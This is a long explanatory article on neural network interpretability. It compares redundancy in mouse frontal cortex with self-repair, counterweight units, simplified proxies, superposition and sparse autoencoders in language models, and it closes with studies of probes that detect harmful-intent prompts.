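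Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, that a second copy of a signal does not always work as a backup. They recorded from the same area on both sides of the brain, with an average of 71 neurons per side. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right. A decoder could predict the choice from either side, and on single trials the two sides almost always agreed.

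The group then briefly silenced one side. On average, the difference in firing between left and right trials recovered to 2.24 spikes per second by the end of the wait, compared with 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time instead of 83.9%. But the results varied widely between mice. In some, each side kept its signal while the other was silent, and recovery was strong. In others, silencing the left side also removed the signal on the right, and neither side recovered it. When Chen and colleagues moved the pole to the other side of the face in a different group of mice, the dominant side of the brain switched too, so which side dominates depends partly on the task.

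Recordings alone would have shown two copies of the choice in both groups of mice, but the copies protected behaviour only when one could persist without the other.

Brains can also compensate more slowly. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that repeatedly silencing one side of the frontal cortex impaired mice's eye movements at first, but the impairment faded over days. Silencing both sides then eliminated the recovered movements.

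### Self-repair in language models

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that processes each word separately. Every part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final total determines a score, or logit, for each possible next word. Researchers find out what a part does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on other text.

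McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the most likely word, which also helped to offset changes in earlier layers. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards a network for coping with missing units. The models are therefore unlikely to have compensated because training prepared them for damage.

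Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from language models. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the score that later parts of the model make up for. If a head directly adds 2 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the self-repair is 1.5. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism, but they identified two contributors.

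One contributor is the normalisation step before the scores, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has a value of 6 in the direction of the correct answer and 8 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 10, so the normalised value for the correct answer is 0.6. Removing a head that supplied 3 of the 6 would lower this to 0.3 if the divisor stayed at 10. But the removal also shortens the stream to √(3² + 8²), or 8.54, so the value falls only to 0.35. The other contributor is a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons in late layers, which oppose the head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

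Attention can also hide a part's importance, because the weights a head gives to different words always add up to 1. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three words with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two words shifts its weight to the other, and the output remains 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0.

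### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network usually doesn't react to damage, although the term "repair" suggests that it does. On their account, some later units counteract an earlier unit's signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes what causes them to counteract it.

They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting these core neurons, the group set their activity to a range of values between and beyond those for a true statement and a matching false one. They expressed each value as a dose λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal activity, 0 is halfway between the two statements and −1 is the activity for the opposite statement. Between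 +1 and −1, the contribution of a later unit was approximately

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the unit normally contributes −0.5, which opposes the verdict. If an experimenter removes the core signal by setting λ to 0, the unit contributes +0.5. The unit follows the same equation in both cases, although it appears to compensate for the lost signal.

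Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The size of their effects varied widely. One neuron in Alibaba's Qwen model normally opposed the verdict by 5.7, about 30% of the whole model's effect of 18.8, while one in Meta's Llama opposed it by 0.10 out of 7.8. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change the group audited.

The same work shows a problem with ablation, which can do more than remove a neuron's signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, so its neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to a dose of −2, which pushes the later units twice as far towards "false" as the false statement would.

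This evidence comes from only one task and one position in the text. The researchers also chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses well, but other smooth curves might do so too. Still, the explanation resembles Barrett and colleagues' theory of neurons, in which the death of one neuron releases others from existing inhibition.

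Layers in a language model often partly cancel each other even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 pieces of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such contributions have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern emerged during pretraining. It was absent in GPT-2, an older model in which researchers have repeatedly observed self-repair, so it cannot explain every case of self-repair.

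### How to identify a spare copy

Redundancy among units does not imply that the components a summary leaves out are copies of the ones it keeps. PCA combines exact copies into one component, because they rise and fall together. Different principal components are uncorrelated over the data used to find them, so a component that is left out cannot be a simple copy of one that is kept. It could still be redundant in a nonlinear way. On a ring, for example, cos 2θ is uncorrelated with cos θ and sin θ, but those two determine it completely.

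To find out whether a part is a spare, an experimenter can compare the effect of removing it from the intact network with its effect after the main part has gone:

| Part | Removed from the intact network | Removed after the main part has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copy | No effect | Output gets worse |
| Separate contributor | Output gets worse | Output gets worse by about as much |
| Counterweight | Output gets stronger | Smaller gain, no effect, or a loss |
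| Part with no role in this task | No effect | No effect |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this comparison into a search method. Its main example is a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the main heads that normally supply the name and the backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. The method ranks heads by how much more damage their removal does once the main heads are missing. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. Freezing the selected heads after removing the main ones sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, so the selected heads had been compensating for the loss.

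These backups may already have been active before the removal. In Ahmad and colleagues' equation, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 when λ is 1, because its two terms cancel, and 1 when the core signal is gone. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the same GPT-2 task fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

The same comparison works for dimensions if an experimenter can remove activity along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. Experimenters can do this in an artificial network, but silencing half of a mouse's premotor cortex is much cruder. A dimension may still matter even if the result is "no effect" in both columns. If there are three copies, removing the second after the first has no apparent effect because the third still works. A dimension with no role in one task may also be essential in another, so the experimenter has to repeat the removals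 in combination and on other tasks before treating it as dispensable.

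## Simplified copies of small trained networks

In an artificial network, an experimenter can do the reverse of removing a unit, by keeping a low-dimensional summary of the activity and deleting everything else. The result is a simplified proxy, a copy of the network that runs on the summary. Building and testing one takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record the activity in one part of it.
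2. Fit a summary to the recording, such as the first K principal components.
3. Run the network again, but project that part's activity onto the K dimensions before passing it on.
4. Compare the outputs of the proxy and the original, both on inputs like those in the sample and on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from them systematically.

A proxy is judged by how closely it matches the original network's behaviour, not by whether it gives the right answer. A faithful proxy makes the same mistakes as the original, so one that performs better is also an inaccurate copy.

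### A sentiment classifier that moves along a line

One of the clearest low-dimensional accounts of a trained network concerns classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. These are recurrent networks, which process a review one word at a time. If h is the list of all the units' activities and x is the current word, each step follows the rule

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

After the last word, a weighted sum of the units gives the verdict.

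To understand such a network, researchers look for its fixed points, the states that stay the same when there is no input. The rank-one switch described earlier has two stable ones, at κ = +1.92 and −1.92. The equations of a trained network are usually too complicated to solve for fixed points, so Sussillo and Barak proposed in 2013 to search for them numerically. The search minimises

q(h) = (1/N) × |h − F(h, 0)|²

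which is zero only at a fixed point. It starts from many states that the network visited during the task and adjusts each one until q is close to zero.

Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one. Along certain directions, each new word multiplies any displacement from the fixed point by a constant λ. After ten words, less than 0.1% of the displacement is left if λ is 0.5, but 99% is left if λ is 0.999. The network therefore holds its long-term memory along the directions where λ is close to 1.

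In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to networks trained on Yelp reviews and two collections of film reviews. In their main example, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a line that pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

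Displacements along the slowest direction decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, and those along the next two with time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the effect of the first word is still 84% of its original size (e^(−175/1000)) along the slowest direction, but only 17% along the next two. Most other directions retain almost nothing. The network therefore works mainly by keeping a running count of positive and negative words, which it stores as its position on the line.

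Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly every combination of four network types and three sets of reviews. The mechanism also extends to more than two categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general rule that a network sorting text into N categories has fixed points that form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a line for two categories or a triangle for three.

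### What the line leaves out

This account explains most of what the network does, but a simplified copy based on it classified reviews much worse than the original did. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the copy by replacing the network's update rule with its linear approximation around the nearest fixed point. The error over a single word was only about 10% of the size of the state, but the errors accumulated over a whole review.

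A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the original network, so the copy did not fail because the task is too hard for a linear model. The copy kept every dimension of the state and simplified only the rule for changing it, so its failure does not show that the dimensions outside the line matter.

The networks' accuracy was a separate reason to suspect that the line was incomplete. Several of the trained networks were a few percentage points more accurate on Yelp reviews than a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. A network that only counts words would treat "not good" as praise. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the source of the trained networks' advantage in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), one of the four network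 types. When they shuffled the words in each review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

They then measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to whatever word came next. The words with the largest effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These modifiers pushed the state off the line, and it took five to ten words to return. While it was off the line, the network responded differently to new words. A caricature with two variables shows how this works. Let s be the position on the line, v the sentiment of the current word, and m the displacement from the line, which is 1 just after "not" and 0 otherwise:

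s ← s + (1 − 2m) × v

The word "good", with v = 1, moves the state by +1 on its own and by −1 after "not". In a copy that kept only s, "good" would move the state by +1 in both cases.

In the real network, the displacements lay outside the first two principal components of the activity. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only by looking for changes in how the network responded to words. The displacements were also low-dimensional, since two further dimensions explained 96% of their variance.

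To test whether the network needed this activity, the researchers removed, after every word, the part of the network's state that lay in a three-dimensional space of modifier effects. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had when they shuffled the words, while removing a random three-dimensional space made almost no difference. The removed activity was a small part of the total, but the network's performance depended on it, and it did not duplicate anything on the line. Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex could not provide this kind of direct evidence.

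Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also used what they had learned to improve the bag-of-words model. They let each modifier change the weights of the words that follow it, with an effect that fades exponentially, and gave extra emphasis to the start and end of a review, as the GRU does:

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With start and end effects | 94.37% |
| With modifier words | 95.40% |
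| With both | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full version closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. This is good evidence that the explanation covers most of what makes the GRU better, but the model is not strictly a proxy, because the researchers trained it on the reviews instead of deriving it from the network's activity. Two models can also be equally accurate while making different mistakes. On IMDB film reviews, the improved model was more accurate than the GRU (90.75% to 89.63%), so it cannot have been an exact copy there.

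### Nested brackets

The sentiment studies tested their networks on the same kind of reviews used in training. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, asked whether a simplified copy that works on familiar inputs also works on new ones. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types and up to ten levels of nesting. For example, after the sequence `( [ ] { }`, only the first bracket is still open, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be `)`.

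A known method solves this task with two attention layers. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position by adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In the example, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at depth 1, which is "(". The trained networks, which had two layers with one attention head each, seemed to work in much the same way.

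Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list called a key for each position it could take information from. Here each list had 32 numbers. The score for a position is

score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₃₂k₃₂

and positions with higher scores receive more attention. The group collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to rank the directions by size. In the proxy, the sum stops after the first K directions.

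They then compared the networks on three kinds of sequence. Some had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence but different bracket types. Others had new patterns, and the rest were nested more deeply than any training sequence. The original networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on the deeper sequences.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the proxy made almost the same predictions as the original network on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct. An analyst who tested the proxy only on familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough, and would then have expected the original to fail on new patterns where it succeeded. The same gap between familiar and new patterns appeared when the group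 replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.

One of the leading components encoded whether the depth was odd or even. The wrong positions selected by the simplified head tended to be an even number of steps from the correct one, which suggests that the head kept this coarse feature but lost some finer information about depth. An eight-dimensional proxy did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original network handled correctly.

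An invented attention head with two dimensions shows why removing a low-variance dimension might not matter on familiar inputs. Suppose the keys are (10, 1) for depth 4, (−10, 1) for depth 5 and (10, −1) for depth 6, and the query for depth 4 is (10, 1). If the coordinates are ±10 on the first dimension and ±1 on the second, with each sign equally common, the first dimension holds 99% of the variance. When all three depths are present, the full head gives them scores of 101, −99 and 99, so depth 4 receives 88% of the attention and depth 6 receives 12%. Without the second dimension, depths 4 and 6 both score 100 and receive half each. But if a sequence contains no bracket at depth 6, both the full head and the simplified one put almost all their attention on depth 4, so a test set made up of such sequences would not reveal that anything was missing.

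### A proxy that generalises too well

A simplified copy can also make a network look more accurate than it is. In the trained bracket networks, the second layer put nearly all its attention on one position, so Friedman and colleagues gave all of it to the position with the highest score. This change, called one-hot attention, does not depend on any sample of inputs. The simplified copy was faithful to the original on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper sequences.

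The reason seems to be that the original network spread more of its attention over other brackets at greater depths, even when the correct one had the highest score. If the correct bracket receives 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type receive 30% each, the wrong type receives 60% in total and can determine the prediction. One-hot attention removes this interference, so the simplified copy does not reproduce an error that an analyst would want to know about.

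One-hot attention passed one out-of-distribution test and failed another, so passing one such test does not show that a proxy is faithful in general.

### Computer code

The group then trained somewhat larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in functions from the programming language Java. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the proxy agreed with the original, counting only the cases that the original got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training.

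The gap was small for spaces and for standard words of the language, which can often be guessed from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out because agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages, when Friedman and colleagues reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16. This head appeared to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The mechanism still worked in the unseen languages, but it relied there on dimensions that mattered less in Java.

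There was no discernible difference in the proxies' faithfulness between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. In a separate task, in which networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the proxies remained faithful when a known verb appeared in new combinations, but became slightly less faithful when the sequences were longer than those in training.

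Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small models on a limited range of tasks and that their results may not carry over to large language models. They also simplified only one component at a time. Explanations of a network often cover many components, and simplifying all of them at once could produce larger errors.

They see a similar risk in neuroscience. Early retina research used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Later experiments with more natural scenes found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which the simple stimuli could not have revealed. A summary fitted to a monkey's reaches to eight targets may be incomplete in the same way.

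### Why a useful feature can have little variance

Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the summary to a wider range of inputs could help in some cases. This would address an unrepresentative sample, but a feature can be present in the sample and still fall outside the leading components because the network represents it weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) investigates when this happens.

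In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features of them through separate outputs:

- easy feature: the value of one particular input
- hard feature: whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even

The two features were independent and equally important to the task, and the trained network predicted both perfectly on new examples. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible.

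The group then built proxies of this layer. With two principal components, the proxy was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it was no better than chance on the hard feature until it had at least four components. When they trained networks on additional easy features, the hard one moved to later components. When they dropped the leading components instead of the trailing ones, the proxies lost the easy feature before the hard one.

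Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the weakly represented activity. Shifting the network's state along the direction for the hard feature reversed its answers about that feature, but left its answers about the easy one unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature also took a much smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one.

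Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features' shares but did not close it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, so its variance may be spread over intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the group trained the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to the four relevant inputs.

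The variance a feature took up also depended on factors even less related to how the network used it. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance near the output.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Some image networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. In the networks with binary inputs, combining one common training method with moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours the easier feature.

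Lampinen and colleagues present this link as a possible explanation for the generalisation gaps in the bracket and code networks, but these experiments do not prove it. If unfamiliar inputs require harder features, and harder features have less variance, a summary that keeps the largest components will lose those features. They expect a related bias in sparse autoencoders, which are also trained to reconstruct as much of the activity as possible.

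The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often judge whether a model works like a brain by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Lampinen and colleagues applied this method to their own networks. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less like each other than like a network that computed only easy features.

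If brains have the same bias, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording and still miss the most complex signals. Lampinen and colleagues call this idea speculative, because brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy, which may produce other biases. The prominence of movement signals in mouse cortex is compatible with the idea.

### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

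An experimenter can also leave the remainder alone and change only the activity within the summary. In subspace activation patching, the experimenter runs a network on input B but sets its activity along a chosen direction to the value it had on input A. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the output can change as though the relevant feature of the input had changed, even when the direction does not carry information about that feature.

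Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, which receives a number x and returns the same number:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3)

Only unit 3 carries the signal from input to output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

For x = 1, the network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value for x = 5 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden states for the two inputs differ by 4 on unit 1 and are equal on unit 2. The patch divides that difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the signal, but unit 3 is still at 1. The patch used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which is never active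 in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task described earlier, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The network uses a signal about which of the two names came first. They swapped activity between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured the percentage by which this reduced the network's preference for the right name.

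Swapping all the activity in one MLP layer increased the preference by 8% rather than reducing it, so the layer did not seem to carry the signal. The group then used optimisation to search the same layer for the single direction with the greatest effect. Swapping activity along this direction alone reduced the preference by 46.7%.

This is possible because the layer has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. They are output-null, like the difference between two motor cortex neurons whose effects on a muscle cancel. When Makelov and colleagues removed the output-null part of the direction, the effect of the swap fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the network had been using the direction, removing a part that has no effect on the output should have made little difference.

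The same method also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, that passed this check. Swapping activity along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7% and made the network choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. After a comparable removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they agree that the examples have been useful to the field.

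The three-unit network gives some support to the first objection. If a proxy keeps only the supposedly illusory direction, the hidden state (x, 0, x) becomes (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is 2 × x/2 = x, which is correct for every input. If the proxy instead deletes that direction, the state becomes (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is always zero. By both tests, the network needs this direction and nothing else. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, since a different choice of axes would make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

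The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because the signal can travel through the residual stream without passing through the MLP layer, and a change of axes would have to mix activity from separate parts of the network. But the three-unit example also shows a limit of replacement as a test, because the one-dimensional proxy reproduces the original's behaviour on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs by activating a unit that the original never uses. A successful replacement shows that the summary contains enough information to produce the behaviour through the network's existing connections. Finding out whether the original network produces it in the same way requires tracing which units and connections carry the signal without intervention.

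## Language models: what current summaries leave unexplained

PCA, the usual first step with brain recordings, works poorly on large language models. A few units can have such large activations that they dominate the variance, and the models seem to store many more features than they have dimensions. Researchers have therefore developed other kinds of summary, but each leaves a large part of the activity unexplained.

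### A few enormous activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a very small number of activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two units, and only at a text's first token and its first full stop or line break.

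One such unit is enough to distort the results of PCA. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and one of them also jumps by 1,000 at one token in every hundred. That unit's variance is then about 9,900, or 71% of the total, and the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 2. If the analyst leaves out the tokens with the jumps, the ratio returns to 4,096.

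The first principal component in this example shows where the special tokens are but almost nothing about what the text means. Real massive activations also carry little information about the text, since Sun and colleagues found that their values stay largely constant whatever the input. But the model needs them to function. They act as bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input, and they cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur. A direction can therefore account for most of the variance and be essential to the network while carrying very little information about the input.

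Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to the value of one unit in the input to a particular MLP layer. When that value is high enough (or low enough, in some models), the layer's output contains massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how they can make Google's Gemma 3 numerically unstable when it runs with 16-bit numbers.

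### Five features in two dimensions

An analyst can deal with massive activations by rescaling the units or leaving out a few tokens, but superposition is harder to deal with. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studied small networks and found that the features formed regular shapes, including pentagons.

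In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, and their directions are 72 degrees apart:

d_k = (cos 72°k, sin 72°k), for k = 1, …, 5

The network's state is the sum of the directions of all active features. To read one feature, a later layer projects the state onto that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or −0.81, so each active feature also affects the readings for the other four:

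| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as an active feature, it identifies the active features correctly in the first two rows but not in the third. There, features 1 and 3 together produce the same state as a weaker version of feature 2, so the layer detects feature 2 and misses both 1 and 3.

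The arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about one input in 2,000 activates two non-neighbouring features and no others. If each is active on 10% of inputs, about one in 27 does.

PCA cannot find these features. When all five are equally common and independent, the variance is the same in every direction of the plane, so PCA returns two components of equal variance along arbitrary axes. The participation ratio is exactly 2, which is the right number of dimensions but does not show that there are five features.

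A network can therefore be simple in two ways. Its activity may stay within a few dimensions, as in the rank-one switch, where one number describes every state. Or it may use only a few features at a time from a very long list. Each state then has a short description, but different states need different features, and over many inputs the activity can fill every dimension. A high dimension count from PCA rules out only the first kind of simplicity.

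*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that its neat shapes may be partly specific to the networks it studied. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that the shapes change with the training objective and with correlations in the data. It also notes that trained language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, so a list of single directions may not describe these models completely.

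### Sparse autoencoders and their error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the second kind of simplicity. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activity pattern x as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here b is a constant pattern, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and the f's are their strengths, which cannot be negative. M is usually much larger than the number of units. The standard early method, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to improve, chooses the directions and strengths to minimise

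|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero but also makes the remaining ones too small. If the activity consists of one feature with strength 1, the objective becomes (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when the estimated strength f is 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9, even if it has learned the feature's direction exactly.

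Researchers test how much the error affects the model by running a simplified proxy with x̂ in place of x and measuring how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the loss for that token rises by 0.22.

A small rise in loss can represent a large drop in ability, because models improve slowly as training compute increases. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4's activations. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

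Some of an autoencoder's error is predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict the error from the original activity. They could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm, which is its overall size at each token. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages of text poorly as smaller ones did.

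An error that can be predicted from the activity in this way is not random noise. The L1 penalty could produce such an error. If every reconstruction were 0.9 times the activity, the error would be 0.1 times the activity, and a linear formula would predict it perfectly. A missing dictionary entry could also leave a predictable error. The part that no linear formula predicts is more puzzling, and Engels and colleagues think it may be fundamentally different from the predictable part. A more thorough search for the right strengths of the dictionary entries reduced it only very slightly, while using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more.

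*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an autoencoder performs on the tasks people care about. It acknowledges that newer designs reconstruct activity better and raise the loss less for a given number of active features.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use dictionary features to trace how a model produces its output on one prompt. The features are nodes, and the links show which features strengthen or weaken others. The graphs also contain error nodes for the part of each layer's output at each token that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

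With error nodes, which represent unexplained activity, the graph adds up to the model's real output. But an error node has no incoming links, so the graph can show that this activity affected the answer without showing what caused it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement, and it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

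### Do the features help with a practical task?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in requests to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from other datasets and included unfamiliar ways of disguising a request. They expected detectors based on a few meaningful features to work better on the unfamiliar prompts, because these detectors would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

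A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of all the activity, separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used one dictionary feature did not fit even the training examples. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The group also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. The activity missing from the reconstruction therefore mattered mainly when the inputs were unfamiliar, as in the small transformers trained on brackets.

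It is less clear why the features did badly. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. The dictionary may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Better training might fix those two faults, but the first explanation would mean a problem with the whole approach.

The group decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though they still consider them useful for exploration. For example, one autoencoder feature revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers removed such clues before training the linear probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the probes' success.

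Other studies give mixed evidence about how general the result is. Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the detector used each feature's highest value across the whole prompt. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched the apparent advantages of autoencoders, including revealing accidental patterns in a dataset. Adding autoencoders to a combination of other methods gave no consistent improvement.

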